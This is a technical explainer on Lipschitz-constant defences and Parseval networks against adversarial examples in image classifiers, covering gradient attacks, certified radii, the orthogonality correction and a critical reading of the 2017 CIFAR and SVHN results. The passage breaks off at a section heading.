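# Parseval networks and Lipschitz defences against adversarial examples in image and text models

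## What does a Lipschitz constant say about adversarial examples?

Lipschitz defences make neural networks more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. They do this by controlling the network's Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how much the output can change relative to the change in the input. If the constant is small and known, a short calculation proves for each input that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. Parseval networks, a 2017 design for image classifiers, were designed to keep the constant small in every layer during training. Later designs fix it exactly, and a smaller body of work has tried to do the same for text models.

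An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It passes the list through a series of layers, computes a score for each class it knows (such as "cat" or "truck"), and predicts the class with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep networks misclassify an image. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training data.

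### Measuring and finding small changes

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how it is measured. A perturbation is the list of differences between the altered picture and the original. Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and its L-infinity norm is the absolute value of its largest entry. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 0.22. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, gives 1 in both norms. A defence against perturbations that are small in one norm can therefore be weak against those that are small in the other, so a robustness figure means little without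 the norm and the perturbation size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why invisible changes can matter so much, using only a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the sum has n weights of average size m. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can raise the score by ε × m × n by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The L-infinity norm of the change is still ε, however large n is. With weights of average size 0.1 and a step of 1/255, the score rises by about 1.2 for a CIFAR-10 picture and by about 59 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, and nobody could see the change in either picture.

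Deep networks are not linear, but many of them behave nearly linearly over short distances, and this suggested a cheap attack. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows which way to move each input number to make the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of full size in that direction:

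altered picture = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. People can still read digits with that much distortion.

One long step relies on the slope at the starting point, but the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point inside the allowed region and takes many shorter gradient-sign steps, computing a fresh gradient for each. Whenever a step leaves the region, the attack moves the picture back to the nearest allowed point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this attack the usual test of a defence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats it as the standard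 benchmark attack, and notes that it beats the single step by the most on models trained to be robust.

### The constant, layer by layer

A function f satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds, which makes it the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. Its value depends on the norms used to measure the two changes. Any number above the constant also satisfies the inequality. This matters because an upper bound is enough for a proof, and the exact value is usually too hard to compute. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that, for a smooth function with a single output, the constant in the L2 norm equals the greatest length of the gradient anywhere in the input space.

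A linear layer, the main building block of a network, multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels when you subtract one output from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. Every matrix stretches or shrinks space along certain principal directions, by factors called its singular values. The largest of these is the spectral norm, which is the layer's Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm. For example, a matrix that triples lengths along one axis and halves them along another has a spectral norm of 3. An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation, preserves all lengths and has constant 1. The ReLU, the most common nonlinear step between layers, also has constant 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. A function whose constant is at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz.

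When layers are applied in sequence, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K for K layers. If the first layer can stretch a difference by at most 3 and the second by at most 2, then a difference of length d is at most 3d after the first and 6d after the second. A constant of 1.1 per layer gives a bound of 2.6 after ten layers, 117 after fifty and about 13,800 after a hundred. A constant of 0.9 per layer leaves at most about half a percent of any difference after fifty layers, including the differences the network needs to tell cats from trucks. This is why a constant of exactly one per layer is a popular target.

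Many modern networks also add a block's input back to its output, and the Lipschitz bound for a sum is the sum of the constants. If the block has constant 1, the bound for the sum is 2, and ten such blocks in a row give a bound of 1,024.

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to bound the Lipschitz constant of a trained network layer by layer. For the eight layers of AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, they computed upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of these, which bounds the whole network, is about 793,000. They noted that a small bound would rule attacks out, but a large one does not show that an attack exists, because the direction one layer amplifies most need not be the one the next layer amplifies most. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training, which led to the defences that followed.

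### From a constant to a certified radius

Ruling attacks out takes one more ingredient, the margin. This is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Let F(x) be the list of scores, y the correct class and M the margin, and suppose M is positive, so that the network is right about x. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the scores change by a = F(x + δ) − F(x). Then:

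1. By the Lipschitz condition, ‖a‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂. The attacker has a limited budget of score change.
2. For any rival class j, the gap between y and j changes by a_y − a_j. The other scores are irrelevant to this gap.
3. The attacker does best by spending the whole budget on these two scores in equal parts, pushing y down and j up. Each moves by ‖a‖₂/√2, and the gap shrinks by √2 · ‖a‖₂.
4. The gap after the attack is therefore at least M − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. It stays positive, and the prediction stays the same, whenever

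‖δ‖₂ < M / (L · √2)

The quantity on the right is a certified radius, and the proof that no smaller perturbation can change the prediction is a certificate. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the bound in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. It covers every perturbation inside the radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. It also takes little computation, because one computes L once for the finished network and then needs only a single forward pass to get the margin for each new image.

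The factor of √2 is specific to the L2 norm. If we measure both the image and the scores in the L-infinity norm, each of the two scores can change by the full L · ‖δ‖, so the factor becomes 2. The bound can be tighter when the last layer is linear. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it and multiply that bound by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors, which gives each rival class its own limit instead of one worst-case limit for all of them.

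With a margin of 0.5 and L equal to 1, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.354, which is 90/255 on the scale of pixel steps. If L is 100, the radius falls to about 0.9/255. The certificate is then correct but useless, because the smallest possible edit to an 8-bit picture, one step in one colour channel of one pixel, is larger than that. Even the radius for L equal to 1 is small in the L∞ norm, since a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.354 that changes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture equally changes each by only about 1.6/255.

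Neither the margin nor the constant means much alone, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves the distance an attacker must cover unchanged. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on a single CIFAR-10 picture. One is an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, which wins by a margin of 10.2. Moving the picture in the direction that lowers the margin fastest reaches the decision boundary, where the prediction flips, after an L2 distance of only about 0.07. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius for the same picture is about 0.24. By the formula above, its margin must be near 0.34, about thirty times smaller than the ResNet's. The ResNet's margin falls at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, while the 1-Lipschitz network's margin can never fall faster than √2. Running step 4 backwards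 puts the ResNet's constant at roughly 100 or higher, so the L of 100 in the worked example was a reasonable choice. One picture cannot establish how the two kinds of network compare on average, but it does show that a network can win by a large margin and still be close to a mistake.

A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and it can be far too low. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a small digit classifier in the usual way and computed a median certified radius of 0.012. The median attack they found was about eighty times as long, at 0.97. Most of the discrepancy came from bounding the network layer by layer, which overestimated its Lipschitz constant by a factor of roughly forty.

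One response is to stop asking about the whole input space. A certificate for one picture needs only the slopes near that picture, and Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, built their guarantee on this. Draw a ball of radius R around the picture. For each rival class, find the steepest slope that the gap between the predicted class and the rival reaches anywhere in the ball. Along a straight line from the original picture to the altered one, the total change in the gap is the sum of the slopes on the way, so the gap cannot close before the attacker has covered a distance of

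gap at x / steepest slope within the ball

The argument applies only inside the ball, so the guarantee is the smaller of this distance and R. One repeats the calculation for different values of R and keeps the largest guarantee. A larger ball allows a larger guarantee but may include regions where the function is steeper.

There is a good case for a local bound, because an ideal classifier would be almost flat across large regions and change sharply between them, and its global constant would reflect only the sharp parts. Hein and Andriushchenko compared local and global bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under four training methods. The local guarantee was larger every time, by a factor of up to eight. But the networks had only one hidden layer. Bounding the slope across an entire ball requires following almost every path through the network separately, and the work grows rapidly with depth. The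 slope at the image is easy to compute at any depth, but it guarantees no robustness because the function may steepen a short distance away.

They thought global constants would obviously be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. AlexNet's figure of 793,000 suggests they were right about networks trained without constraints on these constants. The objection is much weaker when a designer holds every layer's constant at one, because the product is then one at any depth. It is still unclear whether such a network can classify well with large enough margins.

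### Penalties, bounds and certificates

Papers on this subject often use "Lipschitz" for three different things, and it is easy to credit one with the merits of another.

A penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows with the network's sensitivity. Szegedy and colleagues proposed one. Another is the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko, which discourages differences between the gradients of the class scores at the training pictures. Parseval networks also belong in this group, because their training pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Training balances the penalty against accuracy. The finished network is probably less sensitive than it would have been without the penalty, but the penalty does not show by how much. If the penalty applies only to gradients at the training pictures, the function can still be steep between them.

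An enforced Lipschitz bound holds by construction, whatever weights training produces. For example, dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm gives the layer a constant of one. This provides a known L for the certificate formula but doesn't guarantee anything about the margin M, which has to come from training. Dividing all the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by a thousand keeps it 1-Lipschitz and leaves its predictions unchanged, but makes the radius certified from L = 1 a thousand times smaller.

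A certificate applies to one prediction on one input. It can be computed for a network with an ordinary architecture, as the radius of 0.012 above was, using a valid but loose upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Some methods, such as randomized smoothing, don't need a Lipschitz bound on the network's layers. Randomized smoothing derives a probabilistic certificate from a vote over noisy copies of the input. A certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model can classify an image confidently but wrongly and still have a valid certificate for that prediction.

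They also stress that neither robustness nor certifiability implies the other. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs generated as it learns, can make the network hard to fool without providing a way to prove it. A linear classifier can be certified because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but if its margins are thin, the certificates will cover only tiny perturbations.

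The same distinction explains why the literature reports two kinds of accuracy. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. The true robust accuracy lies between them, provided that both refer to the same model, norm and size. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly, has certificates for 55 of them at radius 0.25, and still classifies 70 correctly under attack at that radius. Then at least 55 are safe and at least 30 are not, because the model misclassified 20 without an attack and another 10 under attack. The other 15 withstood the attacks tried but have no certificate, so it is unknown whether they are safe.

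Accuracy measured under attack often falls when a stronger attack is tried. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model against perturbations of up to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under a single gradient-sign step, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing with only the first attack would have overstated the model's robustness by more than ten percentage points, and an even stronger attack might lower the figure further.

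Testers have responded by standardising the attacks. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail on it. Using several helps because an attack that fails on one model may work on another, and two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different pictures. The measured robust accuracy is still an upper limit on the true figure. Computing that exactly requires determining, for every test picture, whether any successful perturbation exists. For ReLU networks that problem is NP-complete, and in practice it is too hard to solve for networks of useful size.

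## How does a Parseval network limit its own sensitivity?

When Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the layer bounds in 2013, they gave no algorithm and did not settle how to treat convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, worked out both at Facebook AI Research. Their method keeps the rows of every hidden weight matrix close to orthonormal, meaning that each row has length one and any two rows are at right angles. It also replaces the sums in residual networks with weighted averages. (A hidden layer is any layer before the last.)

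### From the loss to the layers

The method starts from a bound on the loss. Let the adversarial loss be the average loss when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation of size at most ε for each picture. Then

adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + λ · Λ · ε

where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the network and λ is that of the loss function. The proof takes one line. A perturbation of size ε moves the scores by at most Λε, and a move of that size in the scores changes the loss by at most λΛε.

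The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Its λ is at most √2 in the L2 norm and 2 in the L-infinity norm. Suppose a network with Λ = 1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, which is a loss of about 0.05. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 can raise the loss by at most 0.14, so the probability stays above 0.82 and the prediction cannot change. With Λ = 100, the bound allows the loss to rise by 14, which is too much to guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

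Training has to keep both Λ and the ordinary loss small, because both appear in the bound. Shrinking all the scores lowers Λ, but it also makes the probabilities nearly equal, and with ten classes the ordinary loss rises towards 2.3.

Cisse and colleagues give a second reason to want a small Λ, unrelated to attacks. An older theorem bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new data by covering the input space with small balls. One term of the bound is λΛ times the size of the balls, so a smaller Λ allows larger balls, and therefore fewer of them. But the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the theorem motivates a small Λ without giving usable figures.

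Controlling Λ requires a Lipschitz constant for each kind of layer. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, this constant is the spectral norm of W in L2 and the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W in L-infinity.

A convolutional layer slides a small window across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. Take a one-dimensional signal and a window of width 2k + 1. One can write the layer as two steps: copy out the contents of every window, then multiply each copy by W. Each input number appears in up to 2k + 1 windows, so copying can multiply the squared length of a difference by 2k + 1. This gives

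constant of the convolution ≤ √(2k + 1) · spectral norm of W

Parseval networks divide the layer's output by √(2k + 1), which cancels the extra factor. With 3 × 3 windows on an image, each number appears in up to nine windows, so the factor is 3 by the same argument. Copying numbers doesn't increase the L-infinity norm, because the largest entry stays the same however often it appears.

The factor covers the worst case, and many kernels amplify signals far less. Take two kernels of width three, each with one input and one output channel. The kernel (0, 1, 0) copies the signal, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The kernel (1, 1, 1)/√3 adds neighbours together, and on a long constant stretch it multiplies the signal by √3. Both satisfy the Parseval condition, because each consists of a single row of length one. After the rescaling, the adding kernel has a constant of about 1, as intended,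 but the copying kernel shrinks everything to 58% of its original size. With 3 × 3 windows the copying kernel keeps only a third, and ten such layers in a row would leave 1/59,049 of any difference between two inputs. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) made this objection in general terms in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, arguing that the bound is conservative and so biases layers towards low Lipschitz constants and limits what the network can express.

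The remaining problem is the sums in residual networks, which can double the bound at every block. Parseval networks use a convex combination instead, that is, a weighted average whose weights α are non-negative and add up to one:

output = α₁ · (block's input) + α₂ · (block's output)

A Parseval network takes a weighted average of each residual block's input and output, with weights learned in training. If both parts have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the average. But averaging weakens the direct path that carries the input past every block. With equal weights, this path halves the signal at each block, leaving 1/1,024 of it after ten blocks, while the direct path in an ordinary residual network preserves all of it.

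### Tight frames

Parseval networks are named after Parseval tight frames, which generalise orthonormal bases. A frame is a set of vectors that spans a space and may contain more vectors than the space has dimensions. It is a Parseval tight frame if, for every vector y in the space, the squared inner products of y with the frame vectors add up to the squared length of y. An orthonormal basis has this property, and so do three vectors in the plane that point 120 degrees apart and have length √(2/3).

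Those three vectors, placed side by side as columns, form a 2 × 3 weight matrix with orthonormal rows (0.816, −0.408, −0.408) and (0, 0.707, −0.707). The matrix sends any input with three equal entries to zero and preserves the length of any input perpendicular to those. Both singular values are one, so the matrix cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. A matrix with fewer outputs than inputs has to discard some directions, but a tight frame does not shrink the directions it keeps.

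The condition for a wide matrix is therefore WWᵀ = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Cisse and colleagues ask for orthonormal rows but write the condition as WᵀW ≈ I, which cannot hold for a matrix with more columns than rows. In the example, WᵀW is a 3 × 3 matrix that sends (1, 1, 1) to zero, and the identity does not. For a tall matrix, the printed condition is correct, and the columns are orthonormal. The error does not affect the algorithm, because the squared distances of WᵀW and WWᵀ from the identity differ only by a constant, the difference between the two dimensions of W, and so have the same gradient.

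An earlier technique called weight normalization fixes the length of each row but not the angles between rows, so it does not keep the spectral norm small. If all 2,048 rows of a matrix are the same unit vector, an input along that vector produces 2,048 equal outputs, and the matrix stretches the input by a factor of √2,048, or about 45.

One could also aim for L-infinity robustness by keeping the rows orthogonal and rescaling each one so that its absolute values sum to less than one. Cisse and colleagues mention this option but experimented only with the L2 version.

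### The training loop

For each small batch of training pictures, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight matrix and every set of averaging weights.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on all of them.
3. In each hidden layer, apply one correction to the weight matrix: W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW. The small number β sets its strength.
4. Move each set of averaging weights to the nearest set that is non-negative and adds up to one.

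Step 3 is a gradient step on the penalty (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖², where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The gradient in the paper is missing a factor of 2, so the printed update corresponds to a penalty with coefficient β/4 instead of β/2. This matters only when comparing values of β between implementations.

Cisse and colleagues decided against repeating the correction until the rows were exactly orthonormal, because this would take too much computation and the result might lie far from the weights that the gradient step had just found. Standard methods for optimising over matrices with orthonormal rows were also too computationally intensive for them.

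Even a single correction takes a lot of computation for a large fully connected layer, because it multiplies big matrices. To reduce this, the algorithm can draw a random subset of rows and correct only the submatrix they form. The computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so a sample of 30%, which worked well in the paper's fully connected networks, needs about 9% as much as the full step. The step then compares two rows only when both are in the sample, which happens about 9% of the time. Uniform sampling is reasonable as long as the matrix starts out orthogonal and stays nearly so, because no row is then much more important than another. For convolutional layers, the full correction adds little computation to training.

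Step 4 can be solved exactly by subtracting the same number τ from every weight and replacing negative results with zero, with τ chosen so that the new weights add up to one. If a gradient step leaves the weights at 0.7 and 0.5, then τ is 0.1 and the new weights are 0.6 and 0.4. For weights of 1.3 and 0.1, τ is 0.3 and the new weights are 1 and 0, which removes one of the two inputs from the average. Unlike the weight matrices, the averaging layers satisfy their constraint after every update.

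### What one correction does

The effect of step 3 is easy to see in terms of singular values. Write W = USVᵀ, where U and V hold the principal directions and S holds the singular values. Then WWᵀW = US³Vᵀ, because the directions in the middle cancel. A full correction leaves all directions alone and changes each singular value s separately:

s → (1 + β)s − βs³

Values of zero and one do not change. Values between zero and one rise, and values above one fall, provided that β is small enough for the step not to overshoot.

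With β = 0.5, the singular values converge to one very quickly. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step, 0.995 after two and 0.99997 after three. When a singular value is close to one, each step turns its deviation d from one into roughly 1.5d², so the number of correct digits about doubles.

The Parseval correction with β = 0.5 is exactly one step of the simplest version of an iteration that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the best orthogonal approximation to a matrix. Kovarik had published the same iteration a year earlier, and Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) pointed out the connection to Parseval networks in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. As Higham and Schreiber (1988) describe in *Fast Polar Decomposition of an Arbitrary Matrix*, every matrix is the product of a factor with orthonormal rows or columns and a symmetric factor that stretches. The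 iteration converges to the orthonormal factor, and no matrix with orthonormal rows (or columns, if it is tall) is closer to the original. Anil, Lucas and Grosse found that about fifteen steps usually give a close approximation. Convergence is certain if all singular values start above zero and below √2, and scaling the matrix down first can bring them below √2.

However, Cisse and colleagues used a far smaller β of 0.0003 for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One correction then moves a singular value from 0.8 to 0.80009. When a singular value is close to one, each step multiplies its deviation from one by 1 − 2β, or 0.9994, so the deviation takes about 1,150 steps to halve. With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, an epoch (one pass through the data) has 391 steps, so halving takes about three epochs if nothing else moves the weights. A singular value that has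 fallen to 0.1 needs about 10,000 steps, or 26 epochs, to climb back to 0.9.

For SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, β was 0.0001. Halving then takes about 3,500 steps, which is only three quarters of an epoch because the training set is so much larger.

Brau and colleagues observe that regularisation with the right step size is the projection algorithm itself, cut off after a few steps. That is true at β = 0.5. At 0.0003 each correction is about 1,700 times weaker, and it is better to think of a weak spring that pulls the weights towards orthogonality while the loss pulls them elsewhere. Suppose the loss gradient keeps pushing a singular value away from one with constant strength g. Each gradient step moves it by the learning rate times g, and each correction moves it back by 2β times its deviation. The two balance when

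deviation = learning rate · g / 2β

In the CIFAR runs, the learning rate fell in stages from 0.1 to 0.0008 over 200 epochs, but the algorithm does not reduce β to match. Other things being equal, the weights' deviation from orthonormality would be 125 times smaller at the end of training than at the start. So a Parseval network's weights could be nearly orthonormal once it is fully trained, even though they were not halfway through.

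### Why the result is a regulariser

The evidence on how close the weights come to orthonormal is mixed, roughly as this calculation would suggest. Cisse and colleagues found that the singular values in two layers of a fully connected CIFAR-10 Parseval network, trained with 30% row sampling, clustered tightly around one. Ordinary training gave a wide spread, with nearly as many small values as large ones, and adding weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) pushed many of them towards zero. However, Anil and colleagues showed that convergence is slow at β = 0.0003, and warned that the matrices may be far from orthonormal when the loss gradients are large compared with the correction, particularly if training stops early. They saw this in their MNIST experiments, though Parseval training still had a useful regularising effect there.

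Singular values clustered tightly around one can still exceed one. If 28 layers each have a spectral norm of 1.02, the product is 1.74, and a certificate calculated with a product of 1 would overstate the radius by the same factor. The cautious rescaling of convolutions may more than offset this excess, but confirming that would require measuring the trained matrices. Cisse and colleagues reported accuracy under attack but no certified radii. Luo and colleagues write that minimising the penalty ensures a spectral norm of at most one. This would follow for a square or tall matrix if training drove the penalty to zero, but a single small correction per update does not drive it to zero.

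For convolutions, the correction makes the rows of the reshaped kernel orthonormal. But the whole convolution corresponds to a much larger matrix that repeats the kernel at every position, and orthonormal kernel rows do not make that matrix orthogonal. Brau and colleagues note that the extension to convolutions loses the convergence property. Later designs build exactly orthogonal layers instead.

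The algorithm corrects only the hidden layers, and only approximately. For the last layer, which computes the class scores, Cisse and colleagues rely on weight decay, which penalises large weights but sets no upper limit on them. If the hidden layers have Lipschitz constants of exactly one and the last matrix has a spectral norm of 10, the bound for the whole network is 10. The certificate formula divides by this bound, so a value of 10 is not a problem in itself if it is known. But training does not fix the value in advance, so anyone who wants a certificate must compute it afterwards.

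Some later work uses the Parseval penalty for its near-orthogonal weights, not for the Lipschitz bound. *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the penalty to agents that learn a series of tasks, because it makes optimisation easier. The paper describes the Lipschitz constraint as potentially too restrictive and accepts losing it in exchange for faster learning. Adding a layer with a diagonal weight matrix, which rescales each unit separately, helped. Applying the penalty only within groups of units did not significantly improve on using a single group.

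Batch normalization raises a more awkward question about the original experiments, because it can undo the Parseval rescaling. This layer subtracts each channel's mean, divides by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies by a learned factor γ. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) shows that the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation across all channels. A channel with γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore multiplies differences by ten. If Parseval rescaling divides a convolution's output by 3, it also divides the output's standard deviation by 3, so batch normalization directly after the convolution gives the same result as before. A Lipschitz bound requires a limit on γ as well.

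Cisse and colleagues report using batch normalization, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) by default in all the ordinary networks they compared against. For the Parseval networks, they give the value of β but do not say whether they kept batch normalization. Their remark that Parseval networks learn faster than "vanilla networks trained with batch normalization and dropout" may suggest that they removed it. If they kept it without limiting its scale γ, the constants they derive for linear, convolutional and averaging layers do not bound the sensitivity of the whole network.

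*Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) describes an independent implementation of the Parseval correction in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They applied the correction to whole matrices with β = 0.01, which would halve a small deviation in about 34 steps, and fixed both averaging weights at 0.5 wherever two inputs met. Batch normalization precedes every convolution except the first, and their list of changes to ordinary training includes no limit on γ. They also divided each kernel by √(2 · 3 + 1), or about 2.65, because they substituted the kernel size, 3, for k in the original formula. The worst-case argument for a 3 × 3 window requires dividing by 3. The weights in such a network may be much closer to orthonormal than in the original, but neither the convolutions nor the normalization layers have a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of one.

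## Did Parseval networks resist attacks?

In the original experiments, Parseval networks usually resisted attacks somewhat better than ordinary networks, but the attack was weak and the perturbations were very small. In later tests with stronger attacks, Parseval training made some networks more robust and others less robust.

Cisse and colleagues trained wide residual networks, which have fewer but wider layers than standard residual networks. They used 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar tiny photographs in 100 classes) and 16 layers for SVHN. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary network, one with the orthogonality correction alone, and a full Parseval network that also replaces sums with weighted averages. On both CIFAR datasets, they repeated the comparison with adversarial training, replacing half of every training batch with attacked pictures. They also trained fully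 connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### How large were the perturbations?

The attack was always a single gradient-sign step. The paper gives its size as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

ratio = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a weaker attack. At 40 dB, the perturbation's L2 norm is 1% of the image's. At 33 dB, the strongest attack in the main results, it is 2.2%.

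Converting these decibel figures to the usual pixel steps requires accounting for the preprocessing. For the CIFAR datasets, Cisse and colleagues subtracted each colour channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so a typical value in the processed picture has a size of about one. A gradient-sign step changes every value by the same amount, which at 33 dB is about 0.022 standard deviations. If a channel's standard deviation is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the step is 0.0056, or 1.4/255. By the same estimate, 40 dB is about 0.6/255, 45 dB is 0.4/255 and 50 dB is 0.2/255. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round away the last two. The 8/255 step now usual in CIFAR-10 tests corresponds to about 18 dB.

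### The 2017 results

The table gives the accuracy of the wide residual networks in percent.

| Dataset and training | Test pictures | Ordinary | Orthogonality only | Full Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unaltered | 95.63 | 95.82 | 96.28 |
| | 40 dB | 76.62 | 78.79 | 81.76 |
| | 33 dB | 67.21 | 61.38 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | unaltered | 79.70 | 81.07 | 80.72 |
| | 40 dB | 44.62 | 49.97 | 55.41 |
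| | 33 dB | 34.49 | 32.99 | 41.19 |
| SVHN | unaltered | 98.38 | 97.91 | 98.13 |
| | 40 dB | 92.71 | 93.73 | 93.55 |
| | 33 dB | 88.11 | 89.09 | 88.47 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | unaltered | 95.49 | 95.59 | 96.08 |
| | 40 dB | 86.75 | 87.02 | 86.89 |
| | 33 dB | 84.87 | 85.23 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | unaltered | 79.23 | 80.34 | 80.19 |
| | 40 dB | 56.71 | 53.21 | 58.86 |
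| | 33 dB | 51.78 | 52.60 | 39.56 |

The full method's largest gain in accuracy was almost 11 percentage points, on CIFAR-100 at 40 dB. Cisse and colleagues cited this result as evidence that Parseval networks "significantly improve the robustness of vanilla models", particularly under high noise. But at 33 dB, the highest noise in the table, the gain was only 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it was below one point at both noise levels.

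Orthogonality alone did worse than ordinary training at 33 dB on both CIFAR datasets. This roughly fits the theory. The sum in each residual block can double the Lipschitz bound, so the twelve blocks of a 28-layer wide residual network can multiply it by 4,096. On SVHN, where the network has half as many blocks, orthogonality alone did slightly better under attack than the full method.

Adversarial training helped far more than Parseval training at 33 dB. It raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 67.21% to 84.87%, although this probably overstates the benefit because the test used the same kind of single-step attack as the training. Parseval training did better at the smallest perturbations. On CIFAR-100 at 45 dB, a Parseval network without adversarial training reached 66.41%, against 62.53% for an ordinary network with it. Cisse and colleagues concluded that Parseval training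 protects against very small changes to each image and adversarial training helps with larger ones, so combining them works well against larger perturbations.

The paper's own figures don't fit that advice well. On CIFAR-100 at 33 dB, the full combination scored 39.56%, about 12 points below adversarial training alone and slightly below Parseval training alone. The table gives one figure per model and doesn't show variation across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the method or an unlucky run caused the low score.

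On unaltered SVHN pictures, the full Parseval method was a quarter of a percentage point less accurate than an ordinary network, a difference of about 65 of the 26,032 test pictures. The paper's text nevertheless describes Parseval networks as more accurate than ordinary ones on all three datasets.

The fully connected networks are a simpler test of the orthogonality correction, since they have no convolutions or residual sums. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Parseval networks were consistently more robust than networks trained with weight decay. They were as robust as adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the most robust networks combined Parseval and adversarial training.

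### Dimensions and training speed

Cisse and colleagues also measured how much of each layer the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks used, by counting the dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the layer's outputs. In the fourth hidden layer, this was 0.5% of the total for an ordinary network (about ten of 2,048 dimensions) and 56% for the Parseval network (about 1,150). The outputs for a single class took up fewer dimensions, 19% on average, and the researchers suggested that this makes the classes easier to separate.

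Using more dimensions probably doesn't explain the robustness. Cisse and colleagues found it intriguing that the adversarially trained network was also robust, though it used only 0.4% of its dimensions in the same layer. Tsuzuku and colleagues regard the wider use of dimensions as a possible weakness. A layer whose singular values are all close to one cannot discard useless features, and an attacker may be able to exploit them. Neither paper isolates the effect in an experiment.

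The Parseval networks also learned in fewer epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although this is not evidence of robustness. The convolutional ones took less time to train as well. Cisse and colleagues hypothesised that the networks learned faster because their near-orthogonal weights keep the optimisation problem well conditioned.

### Why one gradient step was too weak a test

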